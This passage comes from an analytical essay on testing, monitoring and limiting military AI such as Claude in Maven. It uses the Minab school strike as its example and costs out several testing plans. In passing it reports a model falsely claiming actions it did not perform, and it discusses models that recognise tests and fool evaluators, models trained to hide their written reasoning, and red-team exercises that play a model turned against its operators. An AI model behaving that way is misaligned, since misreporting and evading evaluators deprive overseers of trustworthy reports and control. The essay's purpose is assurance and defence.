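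A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets such a threshold in one stated use. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework treats the safety case as a way to set the threshold. They also criticise developers' claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because the claims include no testable number. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In computer security it means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to an intruder, but AI developers often use it to mean probing a model until it produces something harmful. A developer can probe a model this way for months without learning whether a headquarters would notice a false target.

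Their alternative is to test each system for its intended use, as aviation regulators do when they certify a particular aircraft design. They give an engineering scale for safeguards, on which the lowest grade may fail at most 10 per cent of the times it is needed and the highest at most 0.01 per cent. On the 2024 figures, neither Maven nor the human analysts identified objects accurately enough to reach the lowest grade. But the scale applies to a complete safeguard, and identifying objects is one step in a longer process, so these figures cannot show whether the whole process was safe enough.

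Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a standard for AI because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. But a commander who turns down a model has to rely on people instead, so comparing the two helps the commander choose between them, although the better option may still be too dangerous.

Khlaaf and West's argument is weakest where it dismisses alignment as speculative. In tests using conversations typical of real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes falsely reported having performed actions. If a targeting model falsely reported having checked a site against recent images, a safety engineer could list that as a hazard and estimate its consequences like any other. Alignment researchers can find such hazards, but the military still needs a limit on how often they may occur in a stated use, as Khlaaf and West ask.

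### What each safeguard could catch

The most direct remedy is a set of tests for each important task. To test Claude's work in Maven, testers might prepare 200 realistic target files and put an old record that a recent image contradicts in 20 of them. They could then count how often the model flagged the contradiction, and how often officers caught it after reading the model's confident draft. This test would be well suited to detecting the fault behind the Minab strike, but it would miss any fault that nobody thought to plant, and a model might recognise the files as a test. CNAS therefore recommends test environments that closely imitate real military systems.

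Repeating those tests at every update would show whether a new version had lost an ability, but only for the tasks they cover. Testers would also have to repeat them whenever Palantir changed Maven, because the same model may answer differently if the software around it gives it different information.

Monitoring can catch faults that appear only in real use. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) proposes that every AI-assisted recommendation include the time, the model's version and the supporting evidence, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision. If that evidence had included the date of the school's record, a reviewer could have seen how old the record was before the strike, although CNN's sources suggest that officials might have gone ahead anyway. Monitoring is slow to reveal some errors, because a unit that destroys the wrong building may record the strike as a success until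 somebody examines the ruins.

Kreps also suggests that a high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, while a less certain one would go to a person or require more intelligence. This would be risky in a case like Minab, because a building that the official database labels as military might well receive a high confidence score and skip the review it most needed. Her idea of giving several units identical inputs in an exercise is safer, since it could expose a unit that approves whatever the machine recommends.

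Officers can also monitor the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. This monitoring is more useful for detecting problems than for deciding which models to buy. CNAS warns that if the government refuses to buy any model whose reasoning looks bad, developers may train their models to hide it.

Independent evaluators may notice flaws in a supplier's methods, but a model that recognises tests can still fool them. They also cannot judge a secret use without access to it, or trace training data without the developer's cooperation. CNAS suggests cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how it had trained a model without revealing trade secrets, but these are still difficult to adapt to the properties that matter for trust.

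Limits on a model's use can reduce the harm from undiscovered faults, as can the emergency equipment that SUBSAFE certifies. For example, a model might be able to read target files but not change them. CNAS recommends testing such limits with exercises in which a red team plays a model that has turned against its operators. The team gets the model's access to email or software and tries to do damage without being noticed.

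These limits would not have saved the school, because people acted on the information themselves. Limiting what people could do might have done more, for example by banning strikes on any fixed site that nobody had re-verified within a year unless a named official signed for the risk. Limits can also backfire if they leave soldiers without useful tools. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated operations on WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient, until the government banned Telegram on official devices in September 2024 over fears of Russian spying.

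### Less testing for less dangerous uses

Some supporters of faster adoption think that full testing before use is no longer practical. Suppliers replace their models so often that an article in War on the Rocks calls it obsolete to test a model once and deploy it indefinitely. Scharre (2026) wrote in March that ethical concerns were not what held back military AI. He supported the strategy's emphasis on speed but added that assurance processes "will need to catch up."

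Testers can save a lot of time by concentrating on the uses that could get someone killed. Suppose a headquarters uses one model for 20 tasks, three of which can lead to an attack, and an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer. The error rates below follow the same rule as the drone example and apply if the model makes no serious mistake in the trials.

| Testing plan for each new version | Trials | Expert hours | Error rate ruled out |
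|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trials of every task | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 trials of every task | 60,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 trials of the three dangerous tasks and 50 of each other task | 9,850 | about 1,640 | 1 in 1,000 for the dangerous tasks, 6 in 100 for the rest |

The third plan gives the dangerous tasks the same protection as the second plan, with about a sixth of the work. Ten experts could finish it in roughly a month, which is realistic for a model that will stay in use for four months. An error rate of 6 in 100 may be tolerable for drafting leave forms, where somebody will notice the mistake and correct it.

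It is hard to decide which tasks are harmless, because even routine work such as translation can contribute to targeting. Khlaaf and West describe how Israeli forces in Gaza used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, then used the results to help identify targets, although such models were known to be poor at Arabic. A tool that summarises reports can become dangerous in the same way if someone connects it to Maven. The headquarters would therefore have to classify tasks by how people use the output, and reclassify them whenever that use changes.
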